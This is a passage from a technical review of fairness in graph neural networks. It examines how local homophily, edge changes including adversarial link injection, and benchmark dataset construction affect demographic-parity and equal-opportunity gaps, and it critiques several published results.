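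They then divided each dataset into training and test nodes in two ways. One is the standard random split, and the other puts nodes with common levels of local homophily into the training set and nodes with rare levels into the test set. A parameter γ controls how strict the separation is, with 0 for the random split and 3 for the strict one. For example, if 60% of nodes had high local homophily, 30% medium and 10% low, the formula at γ = 3 would assign 99.5% of the high-homophily nodes to training, 76% of the medium and 0.4% of the low.

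The earth mover's distance measures how much the test nodes differ from the training nodes in local homophily. It is the average amount by which nodes' local homophily would have to change for the two distributions to match. Pokec-Fair had the largest distance of the datasets tested, 0.179, which corresponds to changing about 18% of the average node's contacts.

They trained each of seven models three times on every split. Three were plain GNNs: GCN, GraphSAGE and LINKX, which is designed for heterophilous graphs and processes edges and features separately. The other four were versions of FairGNN and NIFTY, each built once on GCN and once on GraphSAGE. To isolate the effect of the edges, they subtracted the MLP baseline's F1 and ΔSP from every model's scores.

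### Changes in ΔSP on the strict split

The table shows how ΔSP, relative to the MLP, changed between the random split and the strict one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Distance between training and test nodes | All seven models | Plain GNNs | FairGNN and NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 0.037 | −3.4 | −4.7 | −2.5 |
| Tolokers-Fair | 0.082 | +8.6 | +3.3 | +12.5 |
| Pokec-Fair | 0.179 | +13.6 | +13.7 | +13.5 |

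Loveland and Koutra describe the relationship between distance and unfairness as nearly linear. Unfairness rises with distance across the three datasets, but three points are too few to establish a linear relationship, and these don't lie on a line. Unfairness rises about five times as much per unit of distance between the first two datasets as between the last two.

Subtracting the MLP's score causes a bigger problem because the strict split changes the test nodes, which can also change the MLP's own ΔSP. If the MLP's ΔSP falls by 10 points while a GNN's stays the same, the table shows a 10-point increase for the GNN.

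On Tolokers-Fair, NIFTY probably put nearly all the workers in the smaller class. Its F1 was about 0.6 below the MLP's on both splits, so it classified at most 44% of the workers correctly in a two-class task. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has a ΔSP of exactly 0, as *FairGSE* (2025) points out for models that predict only positives. If NIFTY's ΔSP was 0 on both splits, the MLP's must have been 20 points on the random split and 7 on the strict one. Adding these values to the other models' differences from the MLP gives their own ΔSP.

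| Model on Tolokers-Fair | Reported change relative to the MLP | Implied ΔSP, random split | Implied ΔSP, strict split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | +9 | 18 | 14 |
| GraphSAGE | +2 | 15 | 4 |
| LINKX | −1 | 22 | 8 |
| FairGNN on a GCN | +11 | 3 | 1 |
| NIFTY on a GCN | +13 | 0 | 0 |

On this reading, no model became less fair on Tolokers-Fair. Most gaps shrank, and the MLP's shrank more than any other except LINKX's. The absolute scores would show whether this reading is correct, but the published tables contain only differences.

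The result on Pokec-Fair is less doubtful, but most of the reported rise is a shrinking advantage over a very unfair baseline, the MLP. The GCN's ΔSP was 34 points below the MLP's on the random split and 22 points below on the strict one. One of the NIFTY models was 76 points below the MLP, so the MLP's gap was at least 76 points. Only GraphSAGE ended up with a larger gap than the MLP, by 8 points.

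### Rewired graphs

The three real datasets differ in many ways besides homophily, so Loveland and Koutra also rewired each one into a homophilous and a heterophilous version. They chose a target distribution of local homophily for each version, averaging 0.77 for the homophilous one and 0.23 for the heterophilous one. They then used an algorithm to find which nodes to change, and by how much, to reach the target with the least total change.

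Suppose a node has ten neighbours, four of which share its label, and its target share is 0.7. Replacing three of its edges to differently labelled nodes with edges to nodes of its own label gives seven out of ten. The algorithm makes such a swap only if it also moves the other nodes involved towards their targets. When no such swap remains, it adds edges instead. Reaching 0.7 only by adding edges would take ten new neighbours with the same label (14 out of 20), doubling the node's degree.

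The method ended 0.02 to 0.06 away from its targets on Tolokers-Fair and FB-Penn94-Fair. On Pokec-Fair it ended further away, at 0.10 for the heterophilous version and 0.15 for the homophilous one.

The table shows the average change in ΔSP between the random and strict splits for all seven models, again relative to the MLP.

| Rewired dataset | Homophilous version | Heterophilous version |
|---|---|---|
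| Tolokers-Fair | +9.9 | −8.9 |
| Pokec-Fair | +9.3 | −10.6 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | +7.3 | +3.1 |
| Average | +8.8 | −5.4 |

Loveland and Koutra conclude that heterophilous nodes in a homophilous graph are at greater risk of unfair treatment than homophilous nodes in a heterophilous graph. ΔSP increased in all three homophilous versions, which supports the claim about heterophilous nodes, but the claim about homophilous nodes rests on two datasets. They also use this conclusion to explain why the original FB-Penn94-Fair became fairer on the strict split, but ΔSP rose in the heterophilous version of that dataset. Pokec-Fair, which they also class as heterophilous, had the largest increase of the three original datasets.

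The theorem does not predict the result for homophilous graphs either. In the example with ten contacts and a homophily of 0.8, heterophilous nodes have a smaller gap than typical ones unless their local homophily is below 0.1.

Another explanation is possible because the rewiring uses labels but not groups. If women and men tend to have different occupations, giving people more contacts in their own occupation also gives them more contacts of their own gender. The homophilous version then also has higher sensitive homophily, which by itself can widen the gap between groups.

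### How fairness-aware models fared

Loveland and Koutra report that ΔSP rose 8.2 points more for the plain GNNs than for FairGNN and NIFTY across the real and rewired datasets. In their tables, this figure holds only for the rewired datasets, where the average change was +6.4 points for the plain GNNs and −1.8 for the fairness-aware models. On the real datasets, ΔSP rose more for the fairness-aware models (+7.8) than for the plain GNNs (+4.1). Pooling all the results reduces the difference to about 4 points.

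The fairness-aware models are reported to work well on familiar neighbourhoods but to be more susceptible to a shift. After the shift, all four still had a smaller ΔSP than any of the plain GNNs on Tolokers-Fair and Pokec-Fair. On Pokec-Fair, the ΔSP of FairGNN on a GCN went from 71 points below the MLP's to 54 below, while that of LINKX went from 41 to 35 below. LINKX changed less, but FairGNN still had the smaller gap after the shift, so ranking models by change alone favours those that are unfair from the start.

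### Other structural subgroups

Much of the research on unusual neighbourhoods measures accuracy without comparing demographic groups. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares a GCN with two networks that use only node features to make predictions, on two homophilous and two heterophilous graphs. The GCN was more accurate overall than a plain MLP on all four graphs. But on the homophilous graphs, both feature-only networks were more accurate than the GCN on nodes with a local homophily below 0.4.

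They explain this with two nodes that have the same label and similar features but different kinds of neighbours. Averaging over neighbours moves the two nodes' features apart, and the classifier learns mostly from nodes with the more common kind of neighbourhood. Their bound on a subgroup's error depends on how far its averaged features lie from those of the nearest training nodes, and on how much its local homophily differs from that of those nodes.

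Distance from the training nodes also matters in the graph itself. *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) groups nodes by the number of steps to the nearest training node, and accuracy falls as that number grows. A lender that has repayment records for only one part of a network may judge people elsewhere less accurately. This becomes a difference between demographic groups if most of the people far from the records belong to one group. *Toward Fair Federated Graph Learning* (2026) treats poor performance on heterophilous nodes as unfair whatever group they belong to.

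*Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) gives two conditions for a small ΔEO when a model trained on one graph makes predictions on another. ΔEO must be small on the training graph, and each combination of label and group must have similar representations in both graphs. The second condition can fail for one group alone, for example if a lender expands to a city where women's networks differ from those in the training data but men's do not.

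A similar shift can occur by chance within a single graph. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, trained the same models on many random splits and found that the test set's average local homophily explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. They propose sorting nodes by local homophily and label, then dividing them evenly among the test sets. This reduced the variation in accuracy between test sets on 13 of 15 datasets. They did not measure fairness, but ΔSP and ΔEO depend on the same predictions, and a fairness study could also sort by sensitive attribute.

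Local homophily is also only one way to describe a neighbourhood. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) reports that even when homophily stayed constant, the fairness of link predictors changed with other structural properties, such as how evenly information can flow between groups. It also reports that none of the methods it covers was robust to all of these properties.

*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (2022) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the groups around each node. Entropy is 0 if all of a node's neighbours belong to one group and highest if the groups are evenly mixed. The measure can flag segregated neighbourhoods before a model is trained, but it does not use labels, so it cannot identify neighbourhoods where label homophily and sensitive homophily differ. Papers on methods that target local structure still tend to report only graph-wide results.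 For example, *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) attributes unfairness to neighbourhoods dominated by one group but gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO only for all test nodes together.

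## Experiments that add, remove or reassign edges

Loveland and Koutra rewired their graphs while keeping each person's features, label and group the same. Other researchers have changed edges in simpler ways, and their results show how far ΔSP and ΔEO can move when only the edges change.

### Ten types of edge

Qian and colleagues sort nodes into four subgroups by sensitive attribute and true label, which gives ten types of edge. If we call the two sensitive groups women and men, W+ and W− are women with true labels 1 and 0, and M+ and M− are the corresponding men.

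Qian and colleagues expect an edge to make a GCN more accurate for the subgroups it joins when its two nodes have the same label, and less accurate when their labels differ.

ΔEO is calculated from the accuracies for W+ and M+ only, and ΔSP from the accuracies for all four subgroups. The table assumes that half of each group has a label of 1 and that accuracy starts at 80% for every subgroup, so both gaps start at 0. It also assumes that adding edges of one type changes accuracy by 10 percentage points for each subgroup they join.

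| Extra edges join | Accuracy rises for | Accuracy falls for | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W− and W− | W− | | 5 | 0 |
| W+ and W+ | W+ | | 5 | 10 |
| M− and M− | M− | | 5 | 0 |
| M+ and M+ | M+ | | 5 | 10 |
| W− and M− | W−, M− | | 0 | 0 |
| W+ and M+ | W+, M+ | | 0 | 0 |
| W− and W+ | | W−, W+ | 0 | 10 |
| M− and M+ | | M−, M+ | 0 | 10 |
| W+ and M− | | W+, M− | 10 | 10 |
| W− and M+ | | W−, M+ | 10 | 10 |

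In the last row, the model wrongly approves 30% of W− instead of 20%, which raises the women's approval rate from 50% to 55%. It approves only 70% of M+, which lowers the men's rate from 50% to 45%, so ΔSP is 10 points. ΔEO is also 10 points, because the model still approves 80% of W+ but 70% of M+.

Edges between W− and W+ produce the same ΔEO but leave ΔSP at 0, because the extra wrongful approvals offset the extra wrongful refusals. If a gap already exists, the same edges can widen or close it, depending on which group has the higher rate.

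### Two synthetic graphs

Qian and colleagues built two 5,000-node graphs. Every node has 48 features, half of which indicate its label and half its group. In Syn-1, the four subgroups are equally likely. The chance of an edge is 0.8% for two nodes in W−, 0.6% for two in M+, 0.4% for two in W+ or two in M−, and 0.1% or 0.2% for every other pair. In Syn-2, 56% of women and 44% of men have label 1, and edges are densest within W+ and M−.

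| | Syn-1, MLP | Syn-1, GCN | Syn-2, MLP | Syn-2, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all nodes | 78.84 | 86.96 | 71.04 | 78.98 |
| Accuracy, W− | 81.86 | 95.40 | 71.00 | 77.80 |
| Accuracy, W+ (implied by ΔEO) | 81 | 82 | 73 | 88 |
| Accuracy, M− | 76.51 | 78.86 | 73.55 | 81.75 |
| Accuracy, M+ | 76.28 | 92.33 | 65.59 | 64.41 |
| ΔSP | 1.76 | 10.97 | 10.52 | 22.04 |
| ΔEO | 4.35 | 10.37 | 7.57 | 24.09 |

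On Syn-1, the GCN's accuracy rose by 14 points for W− and 16 for M+, the subgroups with the densest internal edges, and barely changed for the other two. The gain for M+ meant more correct approvals for men, and the gain for W− meant fewer wrongful approvals for women. Both changes raise men's approval rate relative to women's, so they add up in ΔSP. With equal base rates, the four accuracies imply a ΔSP of about 13 points. The reported value is a little lower, probably because the base rates in the test set differ slightly.

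The plus and minus signs do not explain the whole pattern. The edge probabilities imply that 66% to 71% of the average node's neighbours share its label in every subgroup of Syn-1. Nodes in W− and M+ differ mainly in having more neighbours, about 17 and 15 compared with 11 in the other subgroups. The GCN also errs towards 0 for women and towards 1 for men, as it would if it used group to predict the label.

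On Syn-2, a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of about 12 points, so part of the gap follows from the labels. The GCN's gap is nearly twice that, although its accuracy is far from perfect. The edges raised accuracy for W+ by about 15 points and slightly lowered it for M+.

Methods designed for fairness gave opposite results on the same edges. FairGNN had a ΔSP of 1.77 on Syn-1 and 1.17 on Syn-2, while NIFTY had 15.77 and 31.87, both worse than the plain GCN.

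### Three existing graphs with edited edges

An MLP and a GCN differ in more than their use of edges, so a cleaner test is to train the same type of model on two versions of one graph. Qian and colleagues did this with the German, Bail and Credit datasets, whose original edges they consider uninformative.

- In German, they removed 4,000 edges between good and bad credit risks of one gender, and added 2,500 edges within subgroups.
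- In Bail, they removed 40,000 edges between defendants of different races with the same label, and added 39,000 within subgroups.
- In Credit, they only removed edges, all between people with different labels in the larger age group. They give the number as 30,000, but their edge counts differ by 300,000.

| Dataset | Share of edges changed | GCN accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30% | 71.5 → 82.1 | 36.7 → 24.5 | 28.8 → 6.2 |
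| Bail | 25% | 84.5 → 92.2 | 7.4 → 10.0 | 4.3 → 4.5 |
| Credit | 21% | 73.6 → 82.6 | 11.5 → 16.9 | 9.6 → 24.3 |

The GCN became more accurate on all three datasets, but ΔSP fell on one and rose on two. In Credit, the removed edges had made users with different labels harder to tell apart in an age group that includes 91% of the users. Removing those edges should raise the true positive rate for that group alone, which widens ΔEO if the group already had the higher rate.

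The gains in accuracy are partly artificial. Sorting edges into types requires the labels of all nodes, including the test nodes, so the edited edges contain information about the test labels. The results are still useful evidence about the unfairness scores, because ΔEO for the same people is 10 or 24 depending on which edges the graph includes.

### Adding links of one kind

In *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone could deliberately make a GNN less fair by adding links. Their experiments also test how sensitive fairness scores are to particular types of edge.

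They use a signed gap, here the women's rate of positive predictions minus the men's, so that the direction is visible. The number of positive predictions in a group is the number of true positives and false negatives together, plus the false positives (FP), minus the false negatives (FN). Dividing by the group's size n gives

$$r_W - r_M = \frac{FP_W - FN_W}{n_W} - \frac{FP_M - FN_M}{n_M} + b_W - b_M$$

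where b is the base rate. Edges don't change the base rates, so they can move the gap only through the errors. Links between W− and M+ should increase FP for women and FN for men, and both changes push the gap in the women's favour. Links between M− and M+ should increase both kinds of error among men, which roughly cancel. Links between W+ and M+ reduce false negatives in both groups and also roughly cancel. Links within M+ reduce false negatives among men only, which moves the gap in the men's favour.

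This analysis assumes that links between nodes with different labels increase errors and links between nodes with the same label reduce them, as is typical in homophilous graphs. It also assumes that new links change errors only in the subgroups they join.

Hussain and colleagues checked the analysis on synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes in each subgroup, adding 5% to 30% more edges and averaging over 100 runs. Edges between W− and M+ changed the gap most, edges within M+ changed it less and in the opposite direction, and the other two kinds had no consistent effect. The errors the analysis had neglected changed little in most cases, though edges within M+ also increased false negatives among W+.

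The effect of the links between W− and M+ peaked and then declined as more were added. A node in these subgroups starts with about 11 neighbours, 71% of which share its label. Because the new links join only half the nodes, increasing the graph's edges by 30% gives each of these nodes 60% more neighbours, and the share with the same label falls to 45%. Hussain and colleagues suggest that such a neighbourhood becomes distinctive in itself, so the GCN can again predict the node's label. In graphs that were already heterophilous, links between W− and M+ moved the gap in the opposite direction.

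They repeated the test on Pokec-z, Pokec-n and DBLP, a network of 20,111 computer scientists grouped by gender. Links between nodes that differed in both group and label again had the largest effect. On Pokec-z, adding such links equal to 10% of the existing edges, or about 62,000, brought the gap to about 20 points when the links disadvantaged the region that was already behind. Reaching that gap in the other direction took 20%, since the links first had to cancel the existing gap. The smaller of the two subgroups joined by the 62,000 links has about 10,500 members, who gained an average of about six contacts each, on top of the 18 they had on average.

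Adding random links had little effect on the gap, and neither did two kinds of edge change designed to reduce accuracy. The links that widened the gap hardly changed accuracy. FairGNN and NIFTY also became less fair.

Hussain and colleagues warn that ordinary links between groups can also make predictions less fair. In the calculation for averaging, more contacts across groups narrow the gap, but that calculation assumes that contacts are typical members of their group. If a platform mostly connects successful men with unsuccessful women, the links reduce sensitive homophily, raise the women's scores and lower the men's. This narrows the gap if women were behind and widens it if they were ahead.

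### Edges chosen to widen the gap

In *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose individual edges to add or remove, aiming to widen ΔSP while keeping accuracy almost constant. They changed 5% of the edges in a Facebook network of 1,045 people grouped by gender and in a subset of Pokec with 7,659 users grouped by region, and 1% of the edges in a version of Credit.

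They tested a plain GCN and three fairness-aware models: a GCN trained with a penalty on ΔSP, FairGNN, and EDITS, which adjusts the data to reduce bias before training. As a control, they changed the same number of edges at random. The table gives ΔSP, averaged over three runs, for the models trained on the changed graph.

| Dataset | Model | Original edges | 5% changed at random | 5% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
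| Facebook | GCN | 6.33 | 4.17 | 14.99 |
| Facebook | GCN with penalty | 4.63 | 1.41 | 15.65 |
| Facebook | FairGNN | 2.71 | 0.18 | 10.64 |
| Facebook | EDITS | 1.36 | 3.86 | 6.15 |
| Pokec | GCN | 8.39 | 7.76 | 6.15 |
| Pokec | GCN with penalty | 1.55 | 2.01 | 7.76 |
| Pokec | FairGNN | 0.80 | 1.79 | 3.91 |
| Pokec | EDITS | 3.32 | 4.62 | 4.85 |

On Facebook, the chosen edges more than doubled ΔSP for every model. The GCN with the penalty was somewhat fairer than the plain GCN on the original edges, but no fairer after the change. A ranking of methods on one version of a graph may therefore not hold when 5% of the edges differ.

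Random changes also moved the scores on Facebook by two to three points. They made three models look fairer and EDITS less fair, so chance could account for about half of EDITS's increase with the chosen edges. The Facebook test set has only about 310 people, so a few changed predictions can move ΔSP by a point or more. On Pokec, random changes moved ΔSP by at most 1.3 points, and EDITS did about as badly with random edges as with chosen ones.

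The edges that are worst for one model may not be worst for another. Zhang and colleagues selected their edges with fairness-aware models in mind, so on Pokec the edges lowered the plain GCN's gap. Another selection method, which assumed a model without fairness training, raised the GCN's ΔSP on Pokec from 8.39 to 44.90 but FairGNN's only to 6.08.

Most of the effect on Facebook came through training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the edges after training, leaving the learned weights the same, the plain GCN's ΔSP rose by 2.8 points, compared with 8.7 when they trained on the changed graph. FairGNN's rose by 1.2 points, compared with 7.9. But for EDITS, the rises were similar in both cases.

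The selected edges do not follow the pattern in Hussain and colleagues' work. On Pokec, they were spread almost evenly over the four combinations of same or different group and same or different label. On Credit, when edges were changed after training, 75% of the selected edges joined people with the same group and label. The particular people an edge connects therefore matter, as well as its type.

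Zhang and colleagues also tested adding links between nodes from opposite groups with opposite labels. On Credit, adding these links at a rate of 1% raised the GCN's ΔSP from 10.61 to 18.58. On Pokec, a rate of 5% lowered it from 8.39 to 2.46, perhaps because the links favoured the region with the lower rate of positive predictions, or because they connected two regions that are otherwise almost separate.

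### New links that narrow the gap

Lu and colleagues tried to add links that make a graph fairer, as a social network could do with its friend suggestions. Their method, FairGuide, does not use the labels of the later prediction task. It favours links between groups and selects those that would spread the groups more evenly over the graph's communities. They compared it with adding the same number of links at random and with adding the links to which a standard link predictor gives the highest probability.

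| Dataset | Links added | ΔSP, original | ΔSP, random links | ΔSP, predicted links | ΔSP, FairGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4% | 12.5 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Pokec-n | 3% | 8.5 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Pokec-z | 1.5% | 9.1 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

Adding random or predicted links changed the GCN's ΔSP by at most 1.5 points. Adding FairGuide's links lowered it by four to seven points, and ΔEO fell too, from 11.9 to 3.1 on Pokec-n. The AUC dropped by about one point or less. On the two Pokec networks, Lu and colleagues also increased the number of added links from 0.5% to 3%, and ΔSP kept falling.

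FairGuide's advantage over random links was less clear in sorting people into communities. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 83.2 to 74.1 with FairGuide's links and to 76.1 with random links, but the gap between the two was smaller than the variation between FairGuide's runs. On Pokec-z, FairGuide's links lowered ΔSP from 77.7 to 70.1, while random links raised it slightly.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Generating Diagnostic and Actionable Explanations for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, searched for small parts of a graph that make a GNN unfair, then removed or repaired them. On Pokec-z, the repairs lowered a GCN's ΔSP from 9.9 to 0.3, but they changed node features as well as edges and lowered the AUC by almost six points. Removing the parts without repairing them also reduced ΔSP but lowered the AUC more.

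The selected repairs tended to remove edges within groups and add edges between them. But when Wang and colleagues replaced randomly chosen edges within groups with edges between groups, fairness did not reliably improve. Like the results of Hussain and colleagues, this suggests that reducing sensitive homophily is not enough if one ignores which nodes the new edges connect.

### Effect per share of edges changed

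Dividing the change in ΔSP by the percentage of edges changed makes the studies roughly comparable. All rows are for a plain GCN trained on the changed graph.

| Study | Graph | Edges changed | Change in ΔSP, points | Points per 1% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pokec subset | 5%, random | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Pokec-n | 3%, random | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Facebook | 5%, random | −2.2 | −0.4 |
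| Qian and colleagues | Credit | 21%, one type | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| Qian and colleagues | German | 30%, four types | −12.2 | −0.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | Pokec-n | 3%, chosen | −7.2 | −2.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | Pokec-z | 1.5%, chosen | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pokec subset | 5%, chosen | +36.5 | +7.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Credit | 1%, one type | +8.0 | +8.0 |

Random edge changes move ΔSP by less than half a point per 1% of edges changed, while deliberately chosen changes move it by up to eight points. The number of edges changed is a poor predictor of the effect, since ΔSP increased less when Qian and colleagues changed 21% of the edges in Credit than when Zhang and colleagues changed 1%.

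The last column is only a rough guide because the effects are not proportional to the number of edges changed. Hussain and colleagues saw a peak and then a decline, and a gap of nine points cannot fall by more than nine, however many edges are added. One percent is also a different number of edges in different versions of a dataset. For the same 30,000 people, the Credit graph has about 200,000 edges in Zhang and colleagues' version and 1.4 million in Qian and colleagues' version.

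### Errors in recorded edges

Real graphs contain errors. For example, people have friends who are not on the platform, follow accounts they never read, or share a payment with someone only once.

The experiments with chosen edges show that a small ΔSP on the recorded graph does not guarantee a small ΔSP on a nearly identical one. They give little evidence of how often ordinary errors cause large changes, because the researchers searched for harmful combinations of edges that would hardly ever arise by chance. They also do not establish an upper limit on the size of the changes, since another search might find a worse combination.

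The random controls are closer to ordinary errors, and their results are mostly reassuring, at least for large graphs. But Hussain et al. and Lu et al. only added random links, whereas missing links are probably the more common error in a social network. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent of group. If colleagues of different nationalities meet at work but use different apps, a network built from one app will lack many of the links between them.

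In the earlier illustration with two equal groups, suppose each person really has 16 contacts, ten of them in her own group, so that ΔSP is 0.20 after averaging. If 5% of all edges are missing, ΔSP is 0.19 when they are missing at random and 0.24 when they are all between groups. If 19% are missing, the values are 0.18 and 0.37.

An auditor can check for this by reporting ΔSP after deleting some edges at random and after deleting the same number only between groups. She should retrain the model each time, because the results on Facebook suggest that keeping the weights fixed would reveal only part of the change.

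## The standard datasets and whether their edges carry information

Researchers mostly test fairness on graphs with six datasets. Three of them, German, Bail and Credit, were ordinary tables with no recorded relationships until Agarwal and colleagues linked people with similar records. The other three, Pokec-z, Pokec-n and the basketball dataset usually called NBA, contain real links from social networks. An edge can be missing or wrong only if it stands for a real relationship, as the edges in these last three do. The edge counts in the table come from Qian and colleagues.

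| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Groups | Label | An edge joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 bank clients | 21,742 | gender | good or bad credit risk | clients with similar credit accounts |
| Bail | 18,876 US defendants | 311,870 | race | bail or no bail | defendants with similar criminal records and demographics |
| Credit | 30,000 credit card users | 1,421,858 | age up to 25, or older | default or no default | users with similar spending and payments |
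| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | 617,958 | region | working field | friends |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | 517,047 | region | working field | friends |
| NBA | 403 players | 10,621 | US or foreign | salary above the median or not | players connected on Twitter |

Agarwal and colleagues computed the edges in German, Bail and Credit from the features, so the edges add no information about anyone beyond what is in the table. They measured the distance between two people's rows and converted it to a similarity, 1/(1 + distance). They then linked pairs whose similarity was at least a fixed share of the highest in the dataset. The share was 80% for German, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit. If two people in German have identical rows, the highest similarity is 1, and the rule links every pair at a distance of 0.25 or less.

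Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, collected the other three. They sampled each of the two Pokec graphs from one province in a 2012 copy of the Slovak network and used the province's two main regions as the groups. For NBA they took player statistics from the 2016–17 season and added the players' links on Twitter.

### Accuracy and gaps with and without the edges

Qian and colleagues ran an MLP, a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY on all six datasets. Earlier papers had often left out the MLP, and some had used different rules for different methods to choose which training epoch to report. Qian and colleagues searched over a range of settings for every model and used one rule for all of them. Among epochs within 5% to 10% of the best validation accuracy, AUC and F1, they chose the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. The scores are averages over five runs.

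| Dataset | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, MLP | ΔSP, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 | 71.5 | 7.25 | 36.67 | 3.28 | 28.78 |
| Bail | 88.1 | 84.5 | 0.76 | 7.43 | 4.42 | 4.31 |
| Credit | 76.9 | 73.6 | 2.26 | 11.47 | 1.78 | 9.61 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 | 69.4 | 2.76 | 4.76 | 1.90 | 5.05 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 | 70.2 | 6.57 | 7.84 | 8.67 | 11.64 |
| NBA | 67.3 | 72.0 | 4.00 | 2.03 | 0.78 | 3.32 |

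On German, Bail and Credit, the MLP matched or beat the GCN on accuracy and had a much smaller ΔSP. On the social networks, the GCN was three to five points more accurate. Its ΔSP and ΔEO were both larger than the MLP's on the two Pokec graphs, but on NBA its ΔSP was smaller and its ΔEO larger.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem with all six datasets is a lack of meaningful information in the edges. Their results support this only for the three datasets built from tables. Dai and Wang had already found a larger benefit from the edges on the social networks, where a GCN was five to eight points more accurate than an MLP. The GCN was also less fair, with a ΔSP of 9.9 against 3.8 on Pokec-z, 9.6 against 3.3 on Pokec-n and 7.9 against 6.0 on NBA. When they gave an MLP extra features describing each person's position in the network, its accuracy rose by about three points and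 its ΔSP rose on all three datasets, so these edges carry information about both the label and the group.

### How the MLP got its small gaps

The audit makes the MLP look fairer on the tabular datasets than it probably was. On Credit, its ΔSP averaged 2.26 with a standard deviation of 4.51, twice the average, which is what five runs give if four have a gap of exactly 0 and the fifth has a gap of 11.3. About 77.9% of the users in Credit do not default, so a model that predicts "no default" for everyone has a gap of 0, an accuracy of 77.9 and an F1 of 87.6. Four such runs and one with an accuracy of 73.0 and an F1 of 81.4 reproduce the reported averages and standard deviations of accuracy and F1.

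If this is right, the MLP gave every user the same prediction in four runs. In the only run where its predictions differed between users, its accuracy was 73.0, its ΔSP 11.3 and its ΔEO 8.9, nearly the same as the GCN's 73.6, 11.5 and 9.6. The selection rule makes identical predictions likely, because they produce no gap between groups and, with such uneven labels, good accuracy and F1. The MLP still ranked the users better, with an AUC of 71.4 against the GCN's 67.6.

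On Bail, the GCN and the MLP had almost the same ΔEO, so neither is fairer by that metric. The base rates of the two races differ by 7.5 points, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 7.5. The GCN had a ΔSP of 7.4. The MLP had 0.76, which is remarkably low for a model with 88% accuracy.

On German, the remaining dataset, the GCN's ΔSP of 36.67 is five times what the base rates would produce. But the MLP's accuracy and F1 imply that it approved about nine clients in ten, compared with about seven in ten for the GCN. Refusing so few clients limits how large the MLP's ΔSP can be.

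### Edges that follow the group more than the label

Loveland and Koutra call the three similarity graphs highly homophilous and attribute their narrow range of neighbourhoods to this. Qian and colleagues report how common each of the ten edge types is, which is enough to compute homophily and correct it for chance.

| Dataset | Label homophily, raw | Label homophily, corrected | Sensitive homophily, raw | Sensitive homophily, corrected |
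|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bail | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

In German and Credit, a link between two people is good evidence that they belong to the same group but almost no evidence about whether they share a label. Averaging along these edges blurs the difference between good and bad risks and sharpens the difference between women and men, or between young and old. That fits the GCN's result on German, where it had a large ΔSP and no gain in accuracy.

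In Bail, by contrast, the edges hardly follow race and do indicate the label, but the MLP already predicts the label well from a defendant's own record. Mixing that record with those of about 33 similar defendants seems to lose more detail than it adds.

### What follows if an MLP does as well

A lender that gets the same accuracy and a smaller gap from an MLP has no reason to use the graph. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on German, NIFTY reduced a GCN's ΔSP to 15.08, but they compared only GNNs, and the MLP in the audit had a ΔSP of 7.25. A method could therefore look successful on this dataset just by learning to ignore the edges, and researchers who compared it only with a plain GCN would not notice.

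The meaning of the gap also depends on where the edges come from. A GNN trained on Pokec can pick up bias from users' friendships. In German, the GCN's extra ΔSP depends on the distance formula and threshold that researchers chose to define the edges, so it isn't evidence about social segregation.

Even when an MLP matches a GCN on a dataset, the edges may be useful in other settings. With few labels, a similarity graph can help by passing information from labelled people to similar unlabelled ones, and Qian and colleagues did not vary the number of labels. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a more general test for graph datasets, which removes the edges and the features separately and counts a dataset as a good benchmark only if performance drops both times. Removing the edges lowers performance on the three social networks but not on German, Bail and Credit.

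This also happens outside fairness research. *Position* (2025), a critique of graph-learning benchmarks, describes nine experiments in which GNNs make predictions about whole graphs, such as molecules. In five of them, the GNNs did at least as well when the real edges were replaced with a fixed pattern unrelated to the data.

### Different data under the same name

Two papers that report results on "Pokec-n" or "Credit" may have used different graphs. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), a survey, warns that the sampling of Pokec varies between papers and that the statistics differ as a result. The differences are large:

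- Pokec-z has 67,797 users in most papers, but 7,659 in *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021), which keeps only people whose region and working field are both known.
- Dai and Wang list 59 features per user and Qian and colleagues 69. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, lists 266 for Pokec-n and 277 for Pokec-z.
- Credit has 1,421,858 edges in the audit and 137,377 in *FairGP* (2024). *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) gives 304,754, which is exactly the smaller graph with every edge counted in both directions and one extra link from each person to themselves.

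Such choices affect the scores. On the full-size Pokec-n, a plain GCN was 70% accurate in the audit and 89% accurate in Sasaki's experiments.

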